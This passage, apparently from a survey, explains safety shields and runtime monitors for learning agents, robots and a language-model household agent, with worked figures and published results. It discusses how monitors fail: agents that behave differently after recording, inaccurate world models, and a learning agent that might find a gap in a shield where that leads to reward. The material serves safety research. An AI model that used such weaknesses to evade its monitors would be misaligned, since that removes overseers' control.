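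They compared this *robust* shield with one that treated the observed frequencies as exact. With small and medium amounts of data, the frequency-based shield often missed the required level of safety, although its agents earned high rewards. The robust shield always reached the required level. With little data, its agents earned less, and in one environment the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could satisfy the requirement. As the data increased, its results approached those of a shield that knew the real probabilities.

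The researchers collected these data in a simulator, where accidents do no harm. Brorholt and colleagues let the agent collect them while it trains, and recompute the shield every 1,000 training runs. They assume that the possible transitions are known, but not their probabilities. A cautious shield blocks unfamiliar actions as well as dangerous ones, so the agent never collects the data that would show an unfamiliar action to be safe. To avoid this, the agent takes a random action in 5% of its steps, and the shield doesn't check these actions, which makes training less safe.

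Caution can also make an agent less safe. In a simulation of two aircraft on a collision course, the robust shield kept the agent on a mediocre route it had found early. The agent had collected data about that route, which made it look safer than unexplored ones. An optimistic version of the shield, which assumes the least dangerous values within the intervals, let the agent try other routes until experience suggested they were dangerous.

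### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (published at a software engineering conference in 2026) presents a monitor that predicts what the agent will do from its past behaviour, whereas the shields above look for the best the agent could do. This is a probabilistic version of the own-plan test from the search section. The monitor's model is a *Markov chain*, which has no actions, only the probability of going from each state to each other state. The monitor can therefore treat the agent as a black box, which suits an agent driven by a language model.

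An expert first writes predicates. For a household robot that must not leave the stove unattended for too long, these are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for longer than the limit". In the unsafe abstract state, the stove is on and the agent has been out of the kitchen for longer than the limit. The program then counts transitions in recordings of the agent. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next 31 of those times, so the estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or 16.85%.

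Counting alone would give a transition that never occurred in the recordings a probability of zero. The program therefore adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert hasn't ruled out as impossible:

probability = (count of this transition + 1) / (count of all transitions from the state + number of permitted transitions from it)

This *smoothing* can distort estimates from a small sample. If the recordings contain ten transitions from a state with four permitted successors, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/14, or about 7%.

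While the agent runs, the monitor computes the probability that it will stay safe from the current abstract state. By default it doesn't limit the horizon, which is reasonable for a household task that soon ends, though the program can also use a finite horizon. If the probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes by stopping the agent or adding a warning to the language model's prompt. The warning names the rule, the current state and the risky transition, but doesn't restrict what the agent does next.

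One set of tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. Some traffic rules set a deadline, such as stopping within 10 s of a yellow light, so the researchers added a countdown to the state. With the threshold θ set to 0.3, the monitor warned before the violation in all seven scenarios and raised no false alarms on safe drives. The longest warning came 15.84 s ahead, but three came less than a second ahead, one of them only 0.01 s. A vehicle that needs 4 s to stop would have had time to stop after only the other four warnings. A stricter threshold of 0.7 gave warnings up to 38.66 s ahead, but it also raised false alarms on every safe drive. At 0.5, the monitor raised them on 75% of safe drives. The researchers used these same safe drives to choose the threshold, so the result of no false alarms at 0.3 still needs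 to be confirmed on new drives.

ProbGuard was also compared with REDriver, which measures how far quantities such as speed and distance are from breaking a rule. With REDriver at its strictest setting and ProbGuard at θ = 0.3, REDriver warned earlier in three scenarios, ProbGuard warned earlier in two, and both warned at the same time in two. The comparison doesn't include a false-alarm rate for REDriver, so it doesn't show which monitor is better.

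The other tests used a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024:

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

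The warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but at least 87% of the runs then ended with neither a violation nor a completed task. The warnings also prevented more violations than stopping at θ = 0.3 or 0.5, and the agent completed about as many tasks with them as it did with stopping at 0.3.

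These results come without a statistical guarantee. The researchers calculate how many recordings they would need to be 95% confident that the monitor's probability is within 10 percentage points of the model's true value. They would need between 185 and 1,016 for driving and between 530 and about 100,000 for household tasks, but they used 30 per scenario or task. In the driving models, a car stays in the same abstract state in more than 99.9% of steps, which makes the calculation for smoothed counts impractical. They therefore use plain frequencies for driving, which again give a transition missing from the recordings a probability of zero.

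### When the agent stops behaving as recorded

More recordings don't help if the agent changes. Suppose that in the recordings the agent drives behind the lorry, holding its speed when clear and braking when close. The Markov chain learned from them gives a 10.9% risk of a crash within three steps from "close". If an update makes the agent hold its speed when close too, the real risk is 87.5%, but the monitor still reports 10.9%. A shield based on an MDP doesn't have this problem because it rates each action separately, whatever the agent usually does. But it requires the probabilities of the environment's responses to each action, including actions the agent has rarely taken.

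A new task, a new language model or the monitor's own warnings could cause such a change. The warnings are meant to make the agent act differently from the recordings, so after a warning the predicted probability no longer describes the agent being monitored. ProbGuard doesn't update its model while the agent runs. The statistical tests described in "Replacing the real system with a finite abstraction" could detect the mismatch, but only after enough surprising events.

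The predictions can be wrong even if the agent doesn't change, because a Markov chain assumes that the next step depends only on the current abstract state. A robot that turned on the stove because its user asked for dinner may be more likely to return than one that turned it on by mistake, but with the three predicates above, both are in the same state. *ProbGuard* names this as a threat to its results, and the calculation of how many recordings are enough doesn't account for it.

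### When the monitor cannot see the state

So far the monitor has had access to the exact current state. But a camera may misjudge the distance to the lorry, so the monitor may have only a *belief*, which is a probability for each state given all the observations so far. To update the belief, the monitor first uses the model to predict which states the system may have moved to, then gives more weight to those that fit the new observation.

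Suppose the vehicle was certainly clear and held its speed, so it is now close with a probability of 10%. The camera reports "close" in 80% of cases when the vehicle is close and in 5% when it is clear. If the report is "close", the probability that the vehicle really is close rises to

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%

For the recorded driver, the risk over three steps is 10.9% from "close" and 1.9% from "clear". The risk given the observation is therefore 0.64 × 10.9% + 0.36 × 1.9% = 7.7%. Prevent simplifies this by using only the most likely state. If the belief in "close" were 40%, it would use the risk from "clear" and report 1.9% instead of 5.5%.

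*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas et al., 2026) combines beliefs with intervals for the probabilities. In its small example, the system starts in a blue state and moves to one of two orange states, which the monitor can't tell apart. In the model, the probability of moving to the dangerous one is known only to be between 10% and 30%. After seeing blue and then orange, the monitor reports a risk of 30%. In longer runs, it can't just take the worst value of each interval, because the same probabilities also affect how well each state fits the observations. Skurka et al. reduce the problem to an MDP in which an imaginary opponent picks the probabilities, and prove that the highest risk can be computed in time polynomial in the number of observations. If the intervals contain the real probabilities, the monitor never reports less risk than an ideal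 monitor with the exact model would.

The program learns the intervals from simulated runs in which the states are visible. It repeatedly finds the observations for which the highest and lowest possible risk still differ widely, then simulates more runs that resemble them. In one test, this cut the number of simulated states needed by about a third.

In a test with two robots, one trying to avoid the other, a monitor based on plain frequencies underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, while a monitor based on intervals almost never did. Averaged over all possible alarm thresholds, the rate of missed dangers was 70.6% for the interval monitor and 76.1% for the frequency monitor, and the rate of false alarms was 21.4% and 17.1%, respectively. Most of the underestimates were small, but they were large in a model that the researchers built with regions the system hardly ever enters.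 The frequencies there came from very few observations, and the frequency monitor rated some highly dangerous runs as nearly safe. In another two-robot test, the interval monitor took 20 ms per estimate and the frequency monitor took 1.8 ms.

The guarantee holds only if the learned model has the right states. When the researchers hid some of the variables from the learning program in a simulation of snakes and ladders, the monitor with intervals sometimes underestimated the risk too. Larger models were also a problem. For an aircraft landing on a runway that other vehicles cross, a model with 1,170 states gave estimates close to the ideal ones. With 10,760 states, every monitor they tried was far off, and with 21,520, the learning didn't finish within 12 hours. Methods for larger systems usually sample possible futures from a neural network instead of listing the states ("Predicting with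 a learned model of the environment").

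## Predicting with a learned model of the environment

All the monitors described so far need a simulator, a set of equations or a list of states. An agent that acts on camera images may have none of these. Its monitor can instead use a *world model*, a neural network trained on recordings of the agent to predict the results of an action.

Predicting complete images takes a lot of computation, so world models usually predict a compressed description called the *latent state*. The network computes this state, a list of numbers, from the latest image and a running summary of the earlier ones. During training, it estimates each new latent state both with and without the new image, and learns to bring the two estimates closer together. It can then run without new images, using each prediction as the starting point for the next, which researchers call "imagining" a future.

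*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* introduced *latent shielding* in 2021. Part of its network learns the labelling function to mark latent states as unsafe. The shield simulates 10 or 20 futures that begin with the proposed action and continue with the agent's policy. It blocks the action if too many of these futures contain an unsafe state. The shield looked two steps ahead in a grid world and six in a driving task. Later work gives its horizon as 15, but that was the length of the imagined runs the agent trained on. In randomly generated grids, the trained agent committed 4.5 violations per episode with the shield and 33.7 without it. A shield that searched the real simulator allowed no violations.

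### Approximate model-based shielding

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) developed latent shielding into a method known as AMBS. With the settings used for Atari games, it checks each action as follows:

1. Turn the current screen into a latent state.
2. Simulate m = 512 futures in the world model. Each begins with the proposed action and then follows the agent's policy, for 15 steps in total.
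3. Judge whether each future stays safe for 30 steps, using a second network, the *safety critic*, for the part after step 15.
4. Carry out the action if the share of safe futures is at least 1 − Δ + ε. Here Δ = 0.1 is the highest risk the shield should accept, and ε = 0.09 is a margin for errors in the estimate.
5. Otherwise, take an action from a backup policy that trains in the world model only to avoid violations.

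This is a sampled version of the own-plan test. At least 99% of the sampled futures must be safe, so the shield refuses an action if six or more of the 512 are unsafe. The wide margin causes false alarms, since an action with a real risk of 5% will nearly always fail. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) describes an earlier version and points out that a designer could subtract the margin instead. The shield would then accept an action if at least 81% of the sampled futures were safe, which would avoid the false alarms but miss dangers.

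Unlike the backup policies in "Dangers beyond the horizon and the use of backup plans", this one comes with no proof that it keeps the system safe from any state. The researchers rely on it only once it has finished learning. If a good backup policy, such as braking, is already known, the shield can use that instead.

### How the critic extends the horizon

Imagined runs usually stop at about 15 steps because prediction errors build up. The safety critic covers later steps by estimating, from any latent state, the average total penalty the agent will incur if it follows its own policy. A violation carries a penalty of 10, and each step of delay multiplies this by 0.997. The penalty for a violation at step t is therefore 10 × 0.997^(t−1), which is 9.17 at step 30 and 9.14 at step 31.

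The shield adds the costs in the simulated steps to the critic's estimate and counts the future as safe if the total is below 9.17. If the critic correctly predicts a violation at step 25, the total is 9.30 and the future counts as unsafe, even though the simulation stopped at step 15. A violation at step 40 adds only 8.89, so the future counts as safe. Two late violations could together exceed the limit, so the method treats the first violation as the end of the run. The published formula doesn't discount the critic's estimate for the steps already simulated, so taken literally it would count a future as unsafe if it had a violation up to about 45 steps ahead.

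The critic's estimate is an average, so if half of the continuations after step 15 lead to a violation, the estimate is at most 5 and the future still counts as safe. The critic therefore extends the horizon only for violations that are almost certain by step 15, such as a crash when a vehicle can no longer stop in time. AMBS trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, which prevents overestimated costs from causing needless refusals but makes the shield more likely to miss a danger.

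### How accurate the estimate is

Two theorems say how many futures the shield has to sample. The first assumes a perfect model. The share of safe futures then differs from the real probability of staying safe by more than ε with a chance of at most δ, provided that

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With m = 512 and ε = 0.09, this gives δ = 2 · exp(−2mε²) = 2 · exp(−8.29), or about 0.05%.

The second theorem covers a learned model. It reserves half of ε for the model's errors, which leaves only half for sampling. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many futures, so the condition becomes

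m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²

With the same settings, δ is 2 · exp(−2.07), or about 25%. To bring it down to 1%, the shield would have to simulate 1,309 futures.

The real chance of a dangerous sampling error is far smaller than 25%, an upper limit that also covers harmless errors. Suppose an action has a real risk of 10% but the model estimates it at 5.5%, an error that uses up the model's whole half of ε. On average, 28 of the 512 sampled futures will then be unsafe. The shield accepts the action only if at most five are unsafe, which has a less than one in a million chance of happening. Safety therefore depends much more on the model's accuracy than on the number of samples.

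The second theorem requires the model to be accurate in every state. The probability it gives to any set of next states must be within ε/n of the true probability, where n is the number of steps. For ε = 0.09 and 30 steps, that is 0.09/30 = 0.003.

Even this condition is not strict enough. Suppose an environment has no danger, but the model wrongly adds a 0.3% risk of an accident at each step. The model meets the condition, but its probability of staying safe for 30 steps is 0.997³⁰ = 91.4% instead of 100%. This error of 8.6 percentage points is almost all of ε, when it should be at most half. With 512 samples, the estimate would be off by more than 9 points about 35% of the time, although the theorem allows only 25%. The version of the theorem in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024)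 limits the error per step to 0.0015, which keeps the total within half of ε.

Meeting such a condition can take a lot of data. A third theorem in the 2023 paper gives a sufficient number of observations for models that count how often each action led to each state. For a grid with four moves and four possible next states, an error of 0.003 and a confidence of 99%, the formula gives about 14 million trials of each move from a single cell, which is more than the 10 million steps the agents in the Atari experiments took in total.

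The 2024 version also covers continuous environments. If the real and predicted positions follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, their means may differ by at most 0.3% of that standard deviation. For a vehicle whose position has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the model would have to predict the mean position to within 0.3 mm. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption quite strong and suggest that it may need to hold only for states that matter for safety. Without evidence that a world model meets the assumption, support for the shield has to come from experiments.

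### Results in games and simulated driving

The 2023 experiments added AMBS to DreamerV3, a method that trains an agent inside a world model. The other agents were DreamerV3 without a shield, DreamerV3 with penalties for violations, and two agents without a world model, IQN and Rainbow. The games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, a difficulty that the earlier search with an emulator had avoided. The table shows the number of violations during training:

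| Game | AMBS | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 with penalties | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 12,638 | 18,745 | 16,802 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| Double Dunk | 66,248 | 877,499 | 359,018 | 188,363 | – |
| Enduro | 132,147 | 167,933 | 174,217 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 10,936 | 427,476 | 567,559 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| Seaquest | 40,147 | 73,641 | 64,679 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

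AMBS had fewer violations than plain DreamerV3 in every game, but the reduction ranged from 97% in Kung-Fu Master to 21% in Enduro. In Enduro, a racing game in which the agent must not crash, IQN and Rainbow had fewer violations than AMBS even though they had no shield. The researchers have no clear explanation and suggest that DreamerV3 may not suit the game. Each agent had only one training run per game, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

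The shield didn't lower the best scores much in any game, and in Seaquest the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550. The researchers think safety and reward were well aligned in these games.

Goodall and Belardinelli's 2024 experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated driving tasks in which the agent steers by camera images towards a series of goals. The shortest route often led through a hazard. The agent kept proposing to drive on and the shield kept braking, so the researchers added a penalty for predicted violations to the agent's training. In the easiest task, averaged over five training runs, the agent with the shield and the simplest penalty committed 9,354 violations in a million frames, compared with 24,996 for DreamerV3 with penalties alone. In a harder task, the shield reduced violations from 52,157 to 29,720, but average reward also fell from 15.8 to 10.6. When the researchers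 extended training on the easiest task to ten million frames, the agent with the simplest penalty became unstable, while two more elaborate penalties kept it stable.

### Why early training is unprotected

These counts include the start of training, when the shield offers little protection. The world model, the critics and the backup policy all begin untrained, so the shield cannot detect a danger or respond well to one.

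An untrained network may also, by chance, mark every state as unsafe. The shield then blocks the exploration that would correct the network, as can happen with the cautious shields that learn probabilities from data. Latent shielding therefore starts with the shield off. In the grid world, the agent played 10 episodes without the shield, which was not fully on until episode 30. AMBS has no such schedule, but the AMBS paper acknowledges that the method gives few guarantees early in training and suggests starting with recorded data or expert demonstrations.

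Some violations are hard to avoid because the network has to learn what an unsafe state looks like. In the grid world, one agent trained with a shield that used the real simulator, so it never entered an unsafe state. Its world model predicted future images less accurately than the world model of the agent with latent shielding. The researchers suggest that the model had trouble representing states the agent had never visited. They call visiting unsafe states during training a necessary sacrifice unless the model can learn about them beforehand.

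### Errors that grow and states the model has not seen

The proof for AMBS shows that if the model's probabilities are off by at most α at each step, their error after t steps is at most αt. Errors in predicted positions can grow faster. Suppose a learned model of the vehicle overestimates the braking by 10%, at 5.5 m/s² instead of 5. If the vehicle brakes from 20 m/s, the predicted position is off by 6 cm after one step, by 1 m after four and by 3.6 m when the vehicle has stopped.

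The monitor makes a new observation before each decision, so the error doesn't carry over from one prediction to the next. But by the next observation it may be too late to stop, as it was for the vehicle on the wet road.

The limit of αt also assumes that the model is equally reliable everywhere. When a simulated future enters a state unlike those in the recordings, the next prediction can be wrong by any amount, and all later predictions build on that error. Drawing more samples doesn't reveal the error, because all 512 futures come from the same network. The shield based on Gaussian processes, described in the section on backup plans, at least predicts a wider range of outcomes where data are scarce.

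Dangerous states are especially likely to be unfamiliar to the model, since a competent agent rarely enters them. AMBS also trains the agent in the same world model that it uses to check the agent's actions. If the model wrongly predicts that a shortcut is harmless, the agent may learn to take it, and the shield will allow it. The resulting accidents can correct the model if they happen during training, when they are added to its data, but this correction stops once training ends.

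### Monitors for robots since 2025

Recent work applies learned prediction to robots that handle objects. These robots' policies usually produce a *chunk*, a short sequence of commands that the robot carries out before it plans again. A monitor can therefore check the exact commands the robot is about to execute, without having to predict what the policy would do later.

*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) predicts, before the gripper closes, whether a grasp will fail. Its world model learns from unlabelled recordings. A simple classifier then learns from about 250 labelled grasps per task to recognise failure in the predicted latent state. To limit the build-up of errors, the world model trains on its own predictions over several steps as well as on single steps from real images.

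They tested the monitor on a real robot with 50 grasps per task. It detected 88% of the failures for cups, all of them for boxes, and 76% for towels. It raised false alarms on 8% of the good grasps for cups and 25% for boxes.

Zheng and colleagues also compared their monitor with detectors that learn only from successful runs and raise an alarm when something looks unfamiliar. One of these detectors, FAIL-Detect, gave a failed grasp of a box a higher risk score than a successful one in only 28% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Their own monitor did so in 97%. Unfamiliarity is therefore a poor substitute for predicted danger, though it is a reason to distrust the model's prediction.

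Another approach simulates futures during training instead of at run time. The *latent safety filters* described in *AnySafe* (2025) use a value function, trained on these simulated futures, that measures how close a latent state is to inevitable failure. At run time, the filter only has to predict the next state and check whether its value is acceptable. This keeps errors from building up over a long prediction at run time, but errors in the world model can still affect what the value function learns. *AnySafe* also lets users specify an unsafe state with an image while the robot is running.

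*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a prediction of future failure with a detector that recognises failure in the current image. The two can complement each other, because the detector doesn't depend on the prediction being right.

The most detailed test of whether prediction helps is in *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The robot's policy already contains a network that predicts video, and the monitor uses it to generate images of the predicted outcome of a chunk of 16 commands. A small network then estimates the risk from these images, the current view, the robot's position and the commands. If the risk is too high, the robot retreats a little and plans again. The check adds 32 ms to a decision that takes 92 ms.

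To get enough hazardous examples, Shan and colleagues altered expert demonstrations, for instance by lowering the gripper into the table or loosening its hold, and ran the altered versions mostly in simulators. This gave them 25,434 labelled examples, of which 7,392 were hazardous.

In 400 simulated trials of familiar tasks in new scenes, the monitor reduced the share of trials with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8%. A version without the predicted images reduced it to 16.8%, so most of the improvement came from the commands and the current view. Prediction helped most with slips and falls, because collisions can often be foreseen from the arm's commanded position alone. In 60 runs on a real robot in situations set up to be hazardous, the monitor reduced hazards from 43 to 6, and the version without predicted images reduced them to 13. The monitor raised three false alarms in 60 runs without obstacles.

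The monitor was less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. Its accuracy, averaged over hazardous and safe chunks, was 92.1% on new examples of familiar tasks and 75.9% on four tasks absent from its training. Guessing would give 50%. The monitor still prevented some accidents in those four tasks, where 17.3% of trials contained a hazard with the monitor and 29.8% without it.

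## Dividing a continuous state space into cells

A shield that computes its verdicts in advance needs a finite list of states, but a position or a speed can take infinitely many values. A few well-chosen predicates, such as "can still stop", reduce these values to a handful of abstract states. Finding such predicates takes insight, though, and for most systems nobody knows any. A more routine method is to lay a grid over the possible values and treat each cell as one state.

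### From points to cells

Suppose the grid for the vehicle and the wall divides distance into intervals of 5 m and speed into intervals of 2.5 m/s. One cell then contains every state in which the vehicle is 45 to 50 m from the wall and moving at 17.5 to 20 m/s. As in the section on finite abstractions, one cell leads to another under an action if the action can take at least one state in the first cell to a state in the second.

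If the vehicles in this cell hold their speed for half a second, the nearest and fastest ends up 35 m from the wall, and the farthest and slowest about 41 m. The cell therefore leads to two cells, one from 35 to 40 m and one from 40 to 45 m. Each vehicle's motion is completely predictable, but the grid doesn't record where in the cell the vehicle started. The uncertainty also grows over time. After another half-second at constant speed, the vehicles are actually 25 to 32.5 m from the wall, but on the grid they could be anywhere from 25 to 40 m, because a vehicle at 41 m shares a cell with vehicles at almost 45 m.

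Dividing the state space into cells makes the shield more conservative. A vehicle at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop, but on this grid, which has 5 m distance intervals, the safe-strategy test accepts the vehicle's cell only if the cell begins at least 60 m from the wall. This is because, at every step, the test treats the vehicle as if it were at the edge of its cell nearest the wall and moving at the cell's highest speed. Reducing the distance intervals to 1 m lowers the limit to 44 m but requires five times as many cells.

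A cell that overlaps the unsafe region has to count as unsafe, even if most of its points are safe, because the shield's only information about the system's state is which cell it is in. If the shield classified each cell by its centre, it would treat the system as safe even in the unsafe part of a cell with a safe centre.

### The bouncing ball

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen et al., 2023) applies this method to a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. The state consists of the ball's height and velocity, which is negative when the ball falls. Every 0.1 s the player either hits the ball or doesn't. A hit works only at a height of 4 m or more. If the ball is falling at less than 4 m/s, the hit speeds it up to 4 m/s, and if it is rising at speed v, the hit sends it down at between 4 + 0.9v and 4 + v m/s. At each bounce the ball keeps a random share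 of its speed, between 85% and 97%. A state is unsafe if the ball is "dead", meaning that it is at most 1 cm above the ground and moving at no more than 1 m/s. Each hit carries a penalty, so the player should hit the ball as rarely as possible.

The ball can become impossible to hit long before it is dead. The height it reaches is proportional to the square of its speed, so a bounce that leaves 85% of the speed, the least possible, leaves only 0.85² = 72% of the height. A ball that falls from 5.5 m may therefore rise to only 3.97 m, after which the player can never hit it again. Even if every later bounce takes away as much speed as possible, the ball needs more than ten seconds to die. A monitor that searched ahead decision by decision would need a horizon of over 100 steps to detect the danger.

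With a grid, the shield can use the horizon-free fixed-point computation from "Dangers beyond the horizon and the use of backup plans". If the cells measure 0.02 m by 0.02 m/s, the lowest row covers heights from 0 to 2 cm. At low speeds, only the lower half of that row is unsafe, but each slow cell in it counts as entirely unsafe. The game against the environment is otherwise the same as in that section, except that the environment now chooses among the cells an action can lead to. In each cell that remains after the computation, the shield permits the actions that can lead only to remaining cells.

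For the ball, the shield permits either both actions or neither in most cells. It forces the player to hit only in a small region. Where both actions are permitted, a learning agent can look for the most efficient way to play.

### Simulations in place of exact transitions

The difficult step is determining which cells lead to which. For two cells of the ball's grid, the program would have to decide whether some height and velocity in the first cell, together with some moment of impact and some loss of speed, lead to the second. Algorithms can decide this, but their running time can grow doubly exponentially. For systems whose equations contain sines and cosines, no algorithm can decide such questions in general (see the next section).

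Brorholt and colleagues therefore used simulations. They placed a grid of evenly spaced points in each cell, with n points along each side, which makes n² points for the ball and nᵏ for a system with k variables. They simulated 0.1 s from each point, assuming the greatest possible loss of speed, and connected the cell to every cell where a simulation ended.

Using simulations gives up the guarantee, because an abstraction can rule out missed dangers only if it includes every real step, and simulations find only some of them. For example, a cell might contain vehicles that are 45 to 46 m from the wall and moving toward it at 10 to 20 m/s. After half a second at constant speed, they are 35 to 41 m away, but simulations from the cell's four corners end at 35, 36, 40 and 41 m. If an unsafe cell lies between 36 and 40 m, the shield will permit an action that can lead into it.

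To find out how much the sampling missed, the researchers simulated 100 million random steps of the ball. With three points per side, more than 99% of these steps matched a transition found by sampling, for every cell side length up to 1. Adding points helped more than shrinking the cells.

They then tested the shields with an agent that acted at random, because a trained agent may rarely attempt anything dangerous. The comparison included JuliaReach, a program that encloses all possible outcomes of a step instead of sampling them:

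| Cell side | Method | Time to build the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 points per side | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 points per side | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 2 points per side | 16 min 49 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 4 points per side | 19 min | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | starting state counted as unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

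Each test of a sampled shield consisted of a million runs. If none is unsafe, the risk per run is below about 5 in a million, with 99% confidence. The published figure for the ball is 1 in a million, which would take about five times as many runs to support. This limit applies to the random agent. An agent that learns could still find a gap in the shield that random play hardly ever reaches, especially if going through it leads to a reward.

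The shields for a voltage converter, an oil pump and a car that follows another car also passed. The converter's shield passed even though the model was missing transitions, so passing such a test reveals little about the model. With cells of side 0.05 and two points per side, the program produced a shield, and no run was unsafe. With three or four points per side, it found the transitions that the first samples had missed, and these led it to conclude that even the starting state was unsafe.

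### Getting a guarantee back

A *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how much outcomes can differ for a given difference in starting states, can restore the guarantee. Two vehicles that start x metres apart and hold the same speed stay x metres apart, and each 1 m/s of difference in speed adds at most half a metre. In the cell from 45 to 50 m and 17.5 to 20 m/s, a simulation from the centre ends 38.1 m from the wall, so every other vehicle that starts in the cell must end within 2.5 + 0.5 × 1.25 ≈ 3.1 m of that point. One simulation therefore covers the range from 35 to 41 m.

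The ball has no such constant around a bounce. If two balls start in almost the same state, then after 0.1 s one may have just bounced while the other is still falling. Their velocities then have opposite signs, no matter how close the balls were at the start.

Without a Lipschitz constant, samples can give only a statistical guarantee. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) derives the number of samples needed to find all transitions with a chosen level of confidence. The number can be large if only a few points in a cell make a particular transition. According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), such guarantees usually allow the model to be wrong in a small part of the state space. With a Lipschitz condition, the guarantee covers the whole space but still holds only with a certain level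 of confidence.

*DARSY* (2026) combines the two approaches for systems that involve chance. It uses sampled steps and a Lipschitz constant to compute an interval for the probability of each transition between cells, then finds a policy with a guaranteed lower bound on its probability of success. The user has to supply the constant or estimate it from data, and estimating it requires further assumptions about how smoothly the system behaves.

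### Shielding before or after learning

A designer can switch the shield on while the agent learns or only afterwards. The 2023 experiments compared these two options, along with unshielded agents that received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each violation. Higher penalties made the unshielded agents safer but never guaranteed safety. The agents with low penalties had the lowest costs because they took risks.

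Agents trained with the shield performed better than agents that received it only after training. In the car-following task, their average costs were 6,912 and 11,371 respectively. The agent shielded only after training had learned a policy that relied on unsafe actions, and the rest of that policy did not suit the shield's replacements. When several safe actions were available, choosing the lowest-cost one reduced this agent's cost by only 5.3% and raised the number of interventions from 13.5 to 17.4 per run.

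Agents in the Snake experiments in the section on probabilities had the opposite problem: they played worse once the shield they had trained with was turned off. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest using the same shield in training and operation.

### How the number of cells grows

The ball's height ranges from 0 to 10 m and its velocity from −14 to 14 m/s. Cells of side 0.02 give a grid of 500 × 1,400 = 700,000 cells, and halving the side gives 2.8 million. Each additional variable multiplies the number of cells by the number of intervals for that variable. A drone has three position coordinates and three velocity coordinates, so with only 100 intervals for each, its grid has 100⁶ = 10¹² cells. Sampling four points per side would take 4⁶ = 4,096 simulations for every cell and action, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ per action over the whole grid.

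This growth also affects divisions that aren't regular grids. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) treats an abstraction as a form of data compression that stores the system's path as a sequence of cells. For systems without random effects or actions, it proves a lower limit on the average squared distance between the real path and its abstract version, for cells of any shape. With N cells and k variables, the limit is proportional to N^(−2/k). Halving the typical distance therefore multiplies the minimum number of cells by 2ᵏ, or 64 for the drone.

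The theorem concerns average accuracy over the whole state space, but a shield needs to be accurate only where the permitted actions change, so there is room for improvement.

One way to use that room is to cover only the system's surroundings. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) built a shield for a robot that discovers obstacles as it drives. The shield's grid covers the robot's heading and a small square around it, and everything beyond the square is treated as unsafe. The researchers compute one shield in advance for each of 400 possible obstacle positions, because a separate shield for every arrangement of obstacles would require 2⁴⁰⁰ shields. While the robot drives, the method combines the shields for the obstacles in view by permitting only actions that all of them permit, and then removes any dead ends this creates.

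The grid includes all possible transitions, so the shield is safe without a sampling argument as long as the obstacles don't move. Building it took just over 3 minutes with the coarsest cells and 19 minutes with the finest, which were about a quarter of the size. Combining the shields took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, but a step lasts 0.1 s in the robot's model, so the method isn't yet fast enough for a robot that can't pause between steps.

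### Coordinates that follow the motion

Rectangular cells work badly if the system moves diagonally or in curves. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, show this with a point that circles a round obstacle at a constant distance, so every point outside the obstacle stays safe forever. But on a grid of 16 square cells, the middle cells overlap the obstacle, and some point in a neighbouring cell moves into one of them. The program removes that neighbour, then its neighbours, until no cells are left.

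The problem disappears if the grid divides the angle and the distance from the centre instead of the two usual coordinates. The distance never changes, so a cell leads only to cells in the same ring. To find the transitions, the program converts each sample point to the original coordinates, simulates the step and converts the result back.

The researchers extended the example to a satellite that can also move inwards or outwards and has to avoid several obstacles. The new coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the computing time from 2 min 41 s to 10 s. The shield checks the satellite's position only at decision points, every 0.05 s, so the satellite could still clip an obstacle between checks.

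Replacing the ball's height with its energy reduced the number of cells from 520,000 to 650 and the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 s. For a mass of 1 kg, the energy is 9.81 × height + velocity² / 2, and it stays constant except when the ball bounces or the player hits it. Whether the ball can still rise to 4 m without a hit depends only on its energy, which must be at least 9.81 × 4 = 39.24. This boundary is a straight line on a grid of energy and velocity, but on a grid of height and velocity it is a curve that only very small cells can follow. A grid of energy and height made every cell unsafe, because those two values don't show whether the ball is rising or falling.

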